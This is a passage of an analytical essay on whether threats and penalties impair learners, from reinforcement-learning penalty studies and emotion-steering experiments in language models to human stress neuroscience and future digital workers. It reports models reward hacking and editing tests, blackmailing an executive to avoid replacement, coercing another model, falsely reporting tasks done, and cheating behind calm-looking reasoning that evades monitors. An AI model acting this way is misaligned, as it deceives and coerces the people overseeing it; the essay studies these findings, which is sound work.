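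If this explanation is right, a language model should also become unproductive when it can reduce its penalties without solving the problem. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports experiments that penalised longer wrong answers more heavily, so a model could reduce its penalties by writing less. In every setting with this penalty, the model eventually wrote very little reasoning and became less accurate. But the same happened in one run without the penalty, so the penalty can't be the only cause.

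The strength of a penalty also matters. Zhu and colleagues' formula makes only a very small change when the model is almost certain of a token, which protects basic skills such as grammar. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that another method, whose penalties have no upper limit, can destabilise training by strongly penalising ordinary punctuation in a bad answer. *DISPO* (2026) found that penalising tokens too heavily after they had become unlikely drove response length towards zero.

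### Later tests of negative-only training

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested penalties alone on three models and got less consistent results. One model, from the same family that Zhu and colleagues used, improved, but less than with both rewards and penalties. The second reasoned worse after training on either rewards or penalties alone. The third made no steady progress with penalties alone and eventually produced garbled characters. With rewards alone, it learned to guess answers without working through the problems, a form of reward hacking.

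Tang and colleagues also varied the weights of rewards and penalties. Doubling the rewards had about the same effect as halving the penalties, so the ratio mattered more than the absolute size of the weights. The best ratio they tried gave rewards half the weight of penalties. Much heavier penalties kept the model's answers varied but slowed its learning.

Penalties seem to do the most damage when a model rarely succeeds. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes models that learned to answer questions by searching for information over several steps. Training repeatedly penalised well-written attempts because their final answers were wrong, and there were too few successes to keep the models' language coherent. Their output became a mixture of letters and symbols, then repetitive text. *R³L* (2026) argues mathematically that a similar effect can occur when failures dominate,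 because penalties can spread probability over so many alternatives that the model loses its structured behaviour.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, so all the feedback was negative. On difficult tests, the model could then solve more problems within 256 attempts than before training. Training only on problems it could already solve tended to reduce that number. The researchers point out that a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem is almost certain to succeed within 256 attempts, so further practice on that problem mostly makes its answers less varied.

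This suggests that the loss of variety depends partly on which problems a model practises, not only on whether the feedback is positive or negative. In the same experiments, Zhu and colleagues' mixture of penalties and weakened rewards reduced the loss without eliminating it. On one set of olympiad problems, the untrained model solved 78.5 percent within 256 attempts, compared with 74.6 percent after training with the mixture and 68.7 percent after training with equal weights. Chen and colleagues used only one set of training problems and fairly small models, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

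Removing penalties altogether is also risky. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) reports that a very small model trained only on positive feedback began giving minimal responses within 20 steps. The kind of mistake penalized matters too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) argues that plausible wrong answers teach a model more than random ones, which makes sense if a penalty works by ruling out the mistake the model is most likely to make.

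### Penalties without evidence of suffering

None of these experiments shows that an agent suffers. The hot stove example works with positive payoffs, and a designer can make every reward in a continuing task negative without changing the best policy. Whether a reward is negative can even depend on the other answers scored with it. Zhu and colleagues note that some training methods subtract a batch's average score from each answer's score. An answer that scores 7 then gets +2 in a batch that averages 5, but −1 in a batch that averages 8. The training program uses that number to adjust the language model afterwards, so the model doesn't receive the −1 as a message while it works. Whether a negative reward could ever involve suffering depends on what kind of mind receives it, which these experiments didn't examine.

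These results show that penalties can make a learner less productive without any fear, by stopping it from collecting information. An owner who penalizes digital workers could therefore lose output even if the workers felt nothing. But this loss occurs only while a worker is still learning from the outcomes of its actions. After training ends and the model stops changing, a threat in its instructions can affect it only through what it has already learned.

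## Threats and distress-like states in language models

In 2025 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in a podcast interview that all AI models tend to do better if people threaten them, for example with physical violence. Windows Central's *I'm going to kidnap you* quotes him as saying that the AI community rarely discusses this because people feel weird about it. A language model might well react to threats, since it learned to write from text in which people react to them. To test whether the reaction improves its work, researchers can add a threat to the prompt, the text a user gives the model.

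### Threats in prompts

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton business school tested Brin's claim in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (2025). They gave five models 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, all multiple-choice. Some prompts threatened to punch the model, report it to HR, kick a puppy, or shut the model down and replace it if it ever got the answer wrong. Others offered a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars. Each model answered each question 25 times with each prompt.

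On average, neither threats nor tips made a meaningful difference. The researchers compared eight altered prompts with a plain one in five models, making 40 comparisons per question set. Five comparisons were statistically significant on the science questions and ten on the engineering questions, whereas chance alone would produce about two in each set. Fourteen of these 15 came from two Gemini models. The most notable gain, nearly 10 percentage points in one model, came from a prompt that combined a promise of a billion dollars with a story about a predecessor who was killed for not checking his work. The shutdown threat, written as an email, lowered both Gemini models' scores on the engineering questions because they responded to the email instead of answering the questions.

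Scores on single questions changed much more, rising by up to 36 points or falling by up to 35. With hundreds of questions, some of the largest changes could be due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 attempts with the same prompt will differ by 36 points or more in about 1.5 percent of cases. Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which questions a given prompt would help.

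Most of the threats depended on the answer, so the scores measure the net effect of any extra effort and any impairment, which was close to zero for these models and questions. However, the models are now several generations old, and a threat to punch them isn't credible because they have no body. A multiple-choice question also gives a model little opportunity to take shortcuts, whereas an agent that works on a program for hours can take them.

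### How researchers find an emotion in a model

Researchers look inside the model to study more than the wording of a prompt. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A concept often corresponds to a direction, a pattern in these numbers that is stronger when the text involves that concept. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

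1. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion.
2. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the fiftieth token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, which leaves what is distinctive about each one:

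$$v_{\text{desperate}} = \bar{h}_{\text{desperate}} - \bar{h}_{\text{all emotions}}$$

4. They removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

Researchers can then measure how strongly a direction is present. They can also add or subtract it while the model is working, which is called steering. In one test, researchers varied only the dose in a user's message about taking the painkiller Tylenol. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" direction grew stronger and the "calm" direction grew weaker, so the directions reflect more than the presence of emotional words.

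Sofroniew and colleagues found that these directions mostly represent whatever emotion is relevant to the text the model is currently reading or writing, including the emotions of fictional characters, rather than a lasting mood. The model can still use earlier text, so a threat at the start of a conversation could influence it much later. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that these findings don't imply that the model feels anything.

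### Desperation and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a test in which Claude had to write a program that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first program was correct but too slow. The "desperate" direction grew stronger after each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. Claude then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. The direction weakened once the program passed the tests.

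Steering showed that the "desperate" direction was a cause of cheating as well as a sign of it. Across a set of similar impossible tasks, adding this direction increased reward hacking, and adding the "calm" direction reduced it. The model's reasoning wasn't obviously poor, since finding the shared property took some skill. But the resulting program passed every test without being able to add up any list it was given, so it would have been useless to an owner who needed that.

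Another experiment came closer to a serious threat. An early version of the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model towards desperation and away from calm raised the rate to 72 percent, while steering it in the opposite direction reduced the rate to zero. According to Anthropic, the released version of the model rarely blackmails anyone.

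Other emotions had less predictable effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because nervousness had been restraining the model. Robinson's volunteers showed similar restraint, making fewer impulsive errors under threat of shock.

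When the researchers weakened the model's representation of "calm", it cheated with outbursts in capital letters. It cheated just as much when they strengthened "desperate", but its written reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. Someone who monitors a model only by reading what it writes could therefore miss the problem, much as managers miss mistakes that frightened employees conceal.

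### The sense that a task is going badly

Desperation may not be the main cause of this cheating. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the models' activations that represents a task going badly, regardless of emotion. Three models wrote stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano or merging computer code, that went either well or badly. The instructions banned emotional words and direct statements of how the task was going, and none of the stories involved cheating. The researchers subtracted the average activations for stories where the task went well from those for stories where it went badly, and called the result "task badness".

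They checked the direction by telling a model that its fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the tests had taken M seconds, varying both numbers. Task badness rose with the number of failures until about ten, then levelled off. It did not rise with the number of seconds.

In the main experiment, researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests. The honest response was to report that the task was impossible, but without steering, the model edited the tests in 97 percent of runs, despite instructions not to. The table shows the results of subtracting task badness from the activations, in amounts relative to their overall size. For runs without cheating, the last column shows how often the model's replies pointed out the contradiction after a fix failed the tests.

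| Amount subtracted | Runs with cheating | Replies that pointed out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | – |
| 0.125 | 83% | – |
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At 0.25, the model still identified the tests as impossible to pass, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Its scores on general tests of ability changed by less than two percentage points. At 0.5, it stopped cheating, but for the wrong reason. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed just after receiving output showing that the test had failed. A designer who wanted a model without distress could therefore remove too much and get one that doesn't detect its own failures.

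Adding task badness had the opposite effect. On another impossible task, adding 0.25 raised the share of runs in which the model cheated from 41 percent without steering to 87 percent. The model identified the contradiction as often as before but gave up on honest fixes sooner. This looks more like a loss of honesty or patience than a loss of ability. More persistence isn't always useful, because in the honest runs on an impossible task, the model kept submitting fixes until it reached the limit.

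Subtracting 0.25 of the desperation direction reduced the cheating rate to 64 percent. Subtracting the same amount of a direction representing impossibility reduced it to 80 percent, and of one representing nostalgia to 83 percent. Nostalgia has no obvious connection with failing software tests, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in almost any emotional direction. Subtracting a random direction made no difference.

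The steering was also much stronger than any natural change. In the ten turns before the model cheated, task badness typically rose from 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the overall size of the activations, about a tenth of the change produced by steering at 0.25. In 73 percent of runs without cheating, task badness at some point reached the level at which the model cheated in other runs. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that the state makes cheating more likely, with no fixed threshold, and explains only part of the cheating.

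The other two models fitted the pattern less well. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. Subtracting it cut cheating from 18.7 to 4.0 percent, but adding it did not increase cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, steering could both increase and decrease cheating on the impossible task, but it had no effect on a task in which the model could copy a competitor's work and the instructions left it unclear whether this was allowed.

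### Models that threaten other models

In these experiments, failure alone was enough to make the model cheat, without any threat. Manager Coercion Bench (2026), a test created by the research group Compassion in Machine Learning, adds personal stakes. An AI model works in a simulated office and needs another model, Atlas, to do a small job such as tidying a data file. Atlas always politely refuses. The first model can send Atlas another message, report that the job is done, or report that it has failed. In the standard version, the first model rates the pressure in each of its own messages on a nine-step scale, from rephrasing the request to threatening Atlas's existence.

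Without being told to apply pressure, four models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations, while two Claude models did so in 1 of 60. In a version that hid the scale from the models, the four made such threats in 109 of 240 conversations when the prompt described them as Atlas's peers, and in 166 of 240 when it described them as Atlas's managers. Owners who threaten digital workers might therefore delegate the threats to other AI systems without asking for them. The test can't show whether threats get more work done, because Atlas refuses whatever happens.

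It does show how what is at stake for the models affects their honesty. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3 were the only models that falsely reported that the job was done. The table gives the number of conversations, out of 30, in which they did so.

| Situation | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Would lose the client if the job wasn't done; no way to report failure | At least 20 | At least 20 |
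| No such threat; no way to report failure | 5 | About the same |
| Could honestly report failure | 1 | 0 |

Removing the threat made Gemini much more honest but had little effect on Grok. Giving the models a way to admit failure almost eliminated false reports from both. The Danish law that protected air traffic controllers who reported incidents similarly made honesty less risky. The 30 conversations were ten office tasks repeated three times, so they amount to fewer than 30 independent tests, but this is unlikely to explain such large differences.

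The models may also have recognised that the situation was artificial. DeepSeek's model, the only one whose full reasoning the researchers could read, mentioned this in 10 of 30 conversations, and it tended to make its most extreme threats in those conversations. A model that treats the office as fiction may threaten Atlas because it expects the story to go that way.

### Mood and the success of an agent

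*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ability more directly than studies of cheating and false reports, which are failures of honesty. The researchers steered a small model, Qwen3-8B, along three dimensions psychologists use to describe emotions: valence (how pleasant the emotion is), arousal (how energised it is) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). Each dimension ran from −10 to 10, with 0 as neutral. The model answered questions in logic, programming and mathematics, wrote stories, and worked as an agent that planned and carried out multi-step tasks.

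Most measures of quality followed an inverted U, with the best results near the middle of the scale. Accuracy was highest at slightly raised arousal (+3), 4.7 percent better than at neutral. Creativity peaked at slightly positive valence (+3). Both results fit what most psychologists would expect in people, although the evidence for the original inverted U in mice is weak.

The agent's overall success peaked at a valence of −3, where it was 16 percent higher than at neutral. This result is harder to reconcile with the claim that unhappy workers do worse. Sun and colleagues suggest that a mildly negative state encourages deeper analysis, and the agent's plans were also more often workable at that level. Unsafe answers became less common too.

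This doesn't mean that fear would help. Psychologists usually describe fear as negative valence, high arousal and low dominance. The agent did best with negative valence and raised arousal, but with raised rather than low dominance, and raising dominance alone improved its success by 28 percent. An unpleasant, energised state in which someone still feels in control is closer to anger or determination than to fear. Control also seemed to matter for the dogs, since those that could stop their shocks did not become helpless.

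Steering any model far enough damages it, as the experiments on task badness showed, and this alone could produce an inverted U. Sun and colleagues partly ruled this out by steering with randomly chosen features, which reduced the variation in performance by about 71 percent. But they picked the best setting on each scale after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate gains, and drew their main conclusions from one small model. The peak at −3 therefore needs replication.

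### Distress that depends on training

Language models differ widely in how much distress-like behaviour they show during difficult work, which suggests that the behaviour is not an unavoidable side effect. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models puzzles and questions and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. Google's Gemma-3-27B scored 5 or more in over 70 percent of the longest conversations, and its responses ranged from grovelling apologies to incoherent strings of emoticons. Among models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, fewer than 1 percent of responses scored that high.

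The difference seems to arise when developers train a model to act as an assistant, after it has learned to predict a huge amount of mostly human text. Soligo and colleagues had models from three families continue the same partly written responses. Before assistant training, the three families expressed similar amounts of distress. The training increased expressed distress in Gemma but reduced it in Qwen and OLMo.

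Gemma's frustration was also easy to reduce. Asking it to stay calm halved its average frustration score on one set of puzzles, though about a tenth of its responses still scored 5 or more. The researchers then trained it on just 280 pairs of replies, one frustrated and one calm, to favour the calm one. The share of high-frustration responses fell from 35 percent to 0.3 percent, and Gemma's scores on mathematics and reasoning tests didn't fall, which suggests that it doesn't need distress to solve problems.

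The researchers found signs that the training had weakened the emotions' internal representations as well as their expression. They warn that it might not do so in more capable models. One reason to take this warning seriously is that Anthropic found a model can cheat under the influence of its "desperate" representation while writing calmly.

Most of the number puzzles were impossible, so the study can't show whether distress stops a model from solving problems it otherwise could. The evidence that distress disrupts real work is anecdotal. Soligo and colleagues mention reports of Gemini deleting an entire project after what looked like a crisis of self-worth.

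### Imitation and limits on thinking

A threatened model might work badly because it imitates frightened people in its training text, who work badly. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. In that case, the model could perform worse without being less able to do the task. Alternatively, a threat might use up something the model needs for its task, as worry seems to use up human working memory. Training could remove the imitation without making the model less capable, but this kind of limit would remain.

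Goldenberg and Gross give reasons to doubt that the emotion directions impose a real limit. They argue that an emotion both interprets a situation and reorganises how the mind responds, for instance by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions. They think Claude partly does the first. But the same human emotion produces variable patterns of brain activity, so they regard a consistent "afraid" direction as more like knowledge of what fear means than like fear. They see no evidence that Claude does the second, because each step of the model's computation has a fixed structure, and the directions influence the output just as any other feature of the context does.

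If Goldenberg and Gross are right, the main explanations for why fear harms human thinking mostly don't apply to Claude. However, a model's attention could still change even if its structure is fixed. Language models contain components that set how much weight each earlier token gets, and these weights depend on the activations, which steering changes. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept evidence of sustained changes across several kinds of processing. The experiments on task badness provide a little of this evidence, since the state builds up over many turns and steering it changes how long the model persists, but they don't show that the state narrows attention.

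So far the results look more like imitation of distress. Distress differs greatly between models of similar ability, and training on 280 examples nearly eliminated it in Gemma. Qwen could still recognise a contradiction after a moderate increase in task badness. A convincing imitation of panic would still disrupt a model's work while it lasted, but the model's owner could probably remove it through training and continue to use threats.

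The clearest sign that threats can impair performance comes from the Gemini models that answered the threatening email instead of the question. A threat adds text that can distract a model, and a model that writes about fear has fewer tokens left for the problem. If it can write 10,000 tokens and uses 1,000 of them to apologise, it has a tenth fewer for the problem. Unlike the limit on a person's working memory, this limit is a setting that an owner can raise by paying for more computing.

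## Whether the impairment would carry over to digital minds

Whether a future digital mind would share this human weakness depends on why fear narrows thinking. The narrowing may be a sensible way to respond to danger, which any mind with limited resources would need to do, or it may be a quirk of animal brains that a designer could leave out.

### Narrowing as a sensible tradeoff

An animal that hears a rustle in the grass rarely knows what caused it. Running away costs some energy whether or not a lion is there. Staying costs nothing if there is no lion, but a great deal if there is one. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, calculates when the animal should run. Suppose running costs $C_R$ and gives complete protection, failing to run from a real lion costs $C_D$, and the probability of a lion is $p_D$. Staying then costs $p_D C_D$ on average, so the animal does better to run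 whenever

$$p_D > \frac{C_R}{C_D}$$

In Nesse's example, an animal loses 100 calories by running and 10,000 if a lion attacks, so it should run if the chance of a lion is more than 1 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, 19 out of 20 flights are unnecessary, but the animal would lose 500 calories on average by staying, five times as much as by running. People put up with smoke detectors that react to burnt toast for the same reason.

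Nesse writes that 99 percent of responses will be false alarms. That is true of noises right at the threshold for responding, but louder noises are more likely to be lions, so the overall share of false alarms would be lower. He is still right about his main point, which is that a frightened animal can be wrong most of the time and yet be following the best rule.

Animals give up careful thought when they respond to danger. In 2007 the neuroscientist Dean Mobbs and his colleagues scanned volunteers' brains while a virtual predator chased them through a maze. The volunteers could get a shock if it caught them. When the predator was far away, part of the prefrontal cortex was more active. As it came closer, activity shifted to the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain that controls fast defences such as freezing and fleeing. Planning an escape is useful only while there is time to carry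 out the plan. If workers respond like this, a punishment that is still days away should do little harm to their thinking.

*Stress-related noradrenergic activity prompts large-scale neural network reconfiguration* (Hermans, van Marle and colleagues, 2011) describes acute stress as shifting the whole brain into a state that favours rapid defence. Brain regions that control the body's stress response and redirect attention worked together more closely in people who reacted more strongly to stress. According to *Dynamic Shifts in Large-Scale Brain Network Balance As a Function of Arousal*, the network that picks out important events works best with the network for deliberate control at moderate arousal. These findings fit the idea that fear reassigns the brain's resources, although a scan can't show that the new arrangement is best.

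Bruce Ellis and Willem Frankenhuis apply similar reasoning to childhood, arguing that growing up in danger can improve the skills needed to cope with danger, even if it impairs other skills. In a 2015 study by Chiraag Mittal and colleagues, adults with unpredictable childhoods were worse at inhibition but better at switching between tasks, at least when the researchers had made them feel uncertain. The researchers couldn't assign childhoods at random, so something else may explain the difference. But task switching is a form of cognitive flexibility, so the result is some evidence against the view that living with threats can only make people less flexible.

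### Narrowing as an accident

The impairment could instead be a side effect of how brain cells work. Datta and Arnsten (2019), in *Loss of Prefrontal Cortical Higher Cognition with Uncontrollable Stress*, suggest that prefrontal cells need a way to stop exciting one another too much. Calcium inside the cells may provide it by opening the same potassium channels that stress chemicals open. If that is the whole explanation, people lose their train of thought under stress because stress happens to trigger this safeguard, which software would not need.

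Datta and Arnsten don't think this is the whole explanation. They say the switch to a more reflexive state may help in danger, and they note that it occurs in rats, monkeys and humans. The same chemicals that weaken the prefrontal cortex strengthen habits and emotional responses, which looks more like coordination than breakdown. Mild stress raises dopamine in the prefrontal cortex only when the animal can't control the stress, which also makes sense because an animal that can't influence what happens has less use for a plan.

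A third possibility is that the alarm was well suited to conditions that no longer exist. *Evolutionary psychiatry* applies this idea to human anxiety: modern life is much safer than the environment people evolved in, so a sensitive alarm now causes a lot of unnecessary suffering. For example, a critical email from a manager may make an employee's heart race as if she had to run, although running would not help.

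The three explanations differ in what they predict about drugs and about minds with other designs.

| Explanation | Effect of a drug that prevents the narrowing | Consequence for a newly designed mind |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible tradeoff | The person deals with danger less well | It would face the same tradeoff |
| Accident of brain chemistry | The person loses nothing | It need not have the problem |
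| Outdated alarm | The person loses something only in the dangers that the alarm evolved for | The designer could choose a better threshold |

The timing of the impairment suggests that the tradeoff is not perfectly adjusted. Thinking should recover once the danger has passed, but in the 2016 meta-analysis, working memory got worse as time passed after the stress began. Staying alert might help an animal whose predator could come back, but it doesn't help a volunteer who has finished a mock job interview.

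### Drugs that protect thinking under stress

Propranolol, a blood pressure drug, blocks beta receptors, one family of noradrenaline receptors. In *Preventing the Stress-Induced Shift from Goal-Directed to Habit Action*, Schwabe, Höffken and colleagues (2011) gave 80 people either 40 milligrams of propranolol or a placebo, then repeated Schwabe and Wolf's 2009 experiment with ice water, chocolate milk and orange juice.

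Stressed people who had taken the placebo again kept choosing the symbol for the unwanted drink, but those who had taken propranolol chose it less often, as unstressed people did. Propranolol had no significant effect on how painful or stressful people found the ice water, which they rated at about 67 out of 100 for pain and about 50 for stress. Cortisol also rose as much with the drug as without it.

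This result would encourage an owner who wanted to frighten workers without making them inflexible, because the drug removed the impairment but not the distress. But the researchers excluded ten people who disliked the drinks, which left only 17 or 18 in each of the four groups. The main statistical test was borderline ($p \approx 0.05$), though the result was clearer ($p < 0.01$) when they compared the end of training with the start of the final test.

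Propranolol does seem to reduce some kinds of distress. In MacCormack (2021), 90 people took the same dose or a placebo before the Trier test. Propranolol made their negative emotions less intense but did not change their judgements about the situation. This result may differ from Schwabe's because ice water mostly causes pain, which we have little reason to expect a beta-blocker to relieve, while a hostile audience causes anxiety. If an owner relies on fear rather than pain, removing the worker's impairment might therefore also remove part of its suffering, while it still understood what would happen if it failed.

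Experiments on monkeys support the protective effect with a different task and different drugs. In *Key Roles of CACNA1C/Cav1.2 and CALB1/Calbindin in Prefrontal Neurons*, researchers tested six macaques on their memory for places. A drug that produces mild stress made the monkeys less accurate, but their accuracy did not drop if they first received betaxolol, which blocks beta-1 receptors, or nimodipine, which blocks some of the channels that let calcium into cells.

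Guanfacine stimulates the alpha-2A receptors that keep the potassium channels closed. *Scientific rationale for the use of α2A-adrenoceptor agonists* reports that it improved several mental abilities in monkeys and made them less distractible and less aggressive. Datta and Arnsten found that daily guanfacine prevented chronic stress from destroying dendritic spines. An owner might therefore also be able to prevent some of the long-term harm, at least in a mind modelled closely on an animal brain.

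### What people lose when they take them

None of these experiments exposed the people or monkeys to danger while they worked, so they could not have shown whether the drug made anyone react to danger too slowly. A monkey that ignores distractions does well on a laboratory task but could miss a leopard in a forest. Nesse gives a medical example of the same problem. Doctors can usually suppress a cough safely, but suppressing it too much after surgery can lead to pneumonia.

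*Acute stress leaves fear generalization in healthy individuals intact* reports that propranolol can weaken people's ability to learn that a place is dangerous. In experiments described in *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma*, people who took propranolol before hearing a disturbing story remembered the story in general as well as others did, but remembered less of its stressful parts. Hermans and colleagues found that a beta-blocker reduced the brain's shift towards vigilance, whereas a drug that stops the body making cortisol did not.

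The tradeoff explanation predicts these losses, since the drug made people worse at noticing or remembering threats. The losses also fit the outdated-alarm explanation, because they would matter to someone living among lions but hardly to a programmer.

*Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates* describes an experiment in which propranolol made people rely more on what they already expected. They were slower to adjust when the rules were uncertain and kept changing. Noradrenaline apparently helps people notice that the world has changed, so a programmer without enough of it might stay calm while fixing the wrong problem.

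Whether propranolol helps or harms thinking also depends on the person and the task. *Inferior frontal gyrus preserves working memory and emotional learning* lists one study in which the drug impaired working memory in healthy young people, one in which it had no effect and one in which it helped. The impairment appeared when people had to manipulate information and not just remember it. Campbell, Tivarus and colleagues (2007) found in *Increased Task Difficulty Results in Greater Impact of Noradrenergic Modulation* that drugs of this kind affected flexible problem-solving more when the problems were harder.

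Propranolol is a crude test of whether a tradeoff is unavoidable, because it acts on the heart and many parts of the brain at once. It may bring a stressed person's noradrenaline signals down to the best level but push a calm person's below it. The designer of a digital mind could change one process and leave the others alone. The drug's drawbacks show that noradrenaline has several useful functions in a human brain. They don't show that every mind must lose flexibility when it becomes less afraid, or that no mind could stay afraid and keep its flexibility.

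### The argument from limited resources

The best argument that fear would impair digital workers is that any mind has limited computing power at a given moment, and fear uses some of it. A threat can motivate a worker only if the worker keeps track of it and lets it influence decisions, which leaves less capacity for the task. Flexible work needs the most capacity because the worker has to consider many possibilities at once. Since this argument doesn't depend on brain chemistry, it implies that fear should be a poor incentive for such work in any mind.

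Global workspace theory, a popular theory of consciousness, would strengthen this argument. As Brian Tomasik explains in *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), the theory holds that many unconscious processes compete and the winner broadcasts its information to the rest of the mind. Consciousness, on this theory, is the broadcasting, and only one item can win at a time. In one computer model of the theory, a broadcast occurs about ten times a second. If fear took up two of every ten broadcasts, only eight would be left for the worker's task.

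On this theory, an owner could not make a worker suffer constantly without also interrupting its work, because pain that was never broadcast would not be conscious. The theory is disputed, and Tomasik notes that news reporting and stock exchanges fit it fairly well. An owner could also run the mind faster to make up for the interruptions. With 13 broadcasts a second instead of 10, the frightened worker would have more than ten left for its task.

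A more basic weakness is that the argument shows only that a threat takes up some mental capacity, not that it takes up much. Remembering that failure brings punishment takes very little memory. Threats take up far more capacity in people because people keep imagining the punishment and watching for signs of it.

A small addition to Nesse's formula shows when this would be worthwhile. Suppose the response prevents only a fraction $e$ of the harm. The mind should then respond only if

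$$p_D > \frac{C_R}{e\,C_D}$$

For the animal that escapes the lion completely, $e$ is 1 and the threshold is 1 percent. If running prevented only a tenth of the harm, the threshold would be 10 percent. When $e$ is close enough to zero, the response is never worthwhile. A programmer who will be punished unless she finds a bug gains nothing from watching the door, and she is more likely to be punished if narrowed attention makes her miss the bug. A well-designed mind in her position would respond to the threat by thinking more carefully.

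This tradeoff weakens the case against threats. A mind should give up careful thought when speed or vigilance would save it, but usually only careful thought could avert an owner's threat. The people in Beilock and Carr's experiment also needed to think well to succeed, yet pressure made the most able of them do worse. That is a good reason to think human alarm responses are poorly suited to mental work, but a weak reason to expect the same of a mind with no evolutionary history.

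Some distraction might remain even in a well-designed mind. A worker facing punishment can avoid it by doing the job, but also by hiding its mistakes, faking a result or escaping. A capable worker might rationally spend a lot of thought on these alternatives. Language models already turn to shortcuts when a task is going badly. High stakes in general can cause this problem, since a large reward also gives a worker reason to cheat, but only a threatened worker also has reason to escape the arrangement altogether.

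### Copied brains and new designs

There is much stronger reason to expect the human weakness in emulations. To behave like the original person, an emulation has to reproduce the effects of noradrenaline and dopamine on brain cells, or something close to them. Its creators would copy the outdated stress response along with everything else, whether or not they understood it. Most of the evidence from human experiments should then apply directly, though it is still uncertain how mild laboratory stress compares with terror.

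A digital mind with a new design might have no fear response like the human one, and its owner could probably train away any imitation of human fear. Hanson wrote about emulations in *The Age of Em*, and these would copy human brains. Psychology therefore gives more support to his view that control through pain would be inefficient for most jobs than to the same claim about AI systems in general.

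Even for emulations, the protection could be temporary. The first owners might understand brains so poorly that they could only run a copy or switch it off. Later owners might apply the equivalent of propranolol to a copy's prefrontal cortex alone, avoiding some of the pill's side effects.

### Keeping the threat and removing the harm

Owners might be able to avoid the effects of chronic stress without editing a mind. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes "spurs", copies that an emulation makes of itself to do a short task, after which they end or retire. An owner could save a rested worker, threaten a copy of it for a day, delete the copy and start another from the saved version the next morning. A rat's dendrites take days or weeks to shrink, so no copy would exist long enough for such damage to build up.

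Resetting a copy would not prevent the effects of acute stress, which begin within minutes. It would also erase whatever the copy had learned. If each new copy spent an hour of its eight-hour day catching up, the owner would lose an eighth of the working time, and the loss could be much greater in research. Resets are therefore best suited to short, separate tasks, and so is Caplan's scheme of threatening copies that fall short of a record.

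Resets might be worse for a digital worker than a long period of fear. Solomon and Wynne's dogs became calmer once they had learned to avoid the shocks. A copy that started each day from the same saved state would never become calmer in this way unless the owner had saved it after it had calmed down. A calm worker would probably also be more productive.

Some jobs don't need such tricks, because fear impairs vigilance and repetitive work less and may even improve them. But ordinary software also does these jobs most easily. An owner who wants entries checked against a list has little reason to use a mind that can be afraid when a simple program could do it more cheaply. The worrying cases are jobs that need general intelligence but not much originality, which may include reviewing contracts for missing clauses.

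### Making workers willing instead

Removing the impairment while leaving the fear would take remarkable control over the worker's mind. An owner with that much control could presumably make the worker want to do the job, and the threat would then be pointless. Tomasik expects something like this. He argues that humans dislike exertion because their ancestors had to save energy, but that an agent built for a task would enjoy working on it as hard as possible.

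His dialogue gives an even simpler reason to expect little use of threats. One speaker, Alice, points out that every process inside an AI serves the same goal, so the AI can give each one the resources it needs. Threats are useful only when a worker and its owner want different things. Her opponent replies that competition may still be an efficient way to organise complicated work, as it seems to be in the human brain.

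Even a worker that responds to success and failure does not have to suffer when it fails. The philosopher David Pearce has long argued that people could be motivated by "gradients of bliss", in which a setback makes them less happy without making them unhappy. Tomasik imagines teams of digital researchers that work this way and feel pleasure at each small discovery. He also imagines the opposite, "gradients of agony", in which a discovery brings only temporary relief from discomfort. He concludes that if both designs work about equally well, humane concerns could make a real difference to which one people build.

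Reinforcement learning theory gives some support to the idea that digital minds with milder negative feelings could perform as well as those that suffer. Adding the same amount to every reward in a task that never ends leaves the best policy unchanged. But feelings may not work like rewards. A mildly disappointed digital researcher might abandon a bad idea more slowly than a miserable one, and nobody has yet built either kind.

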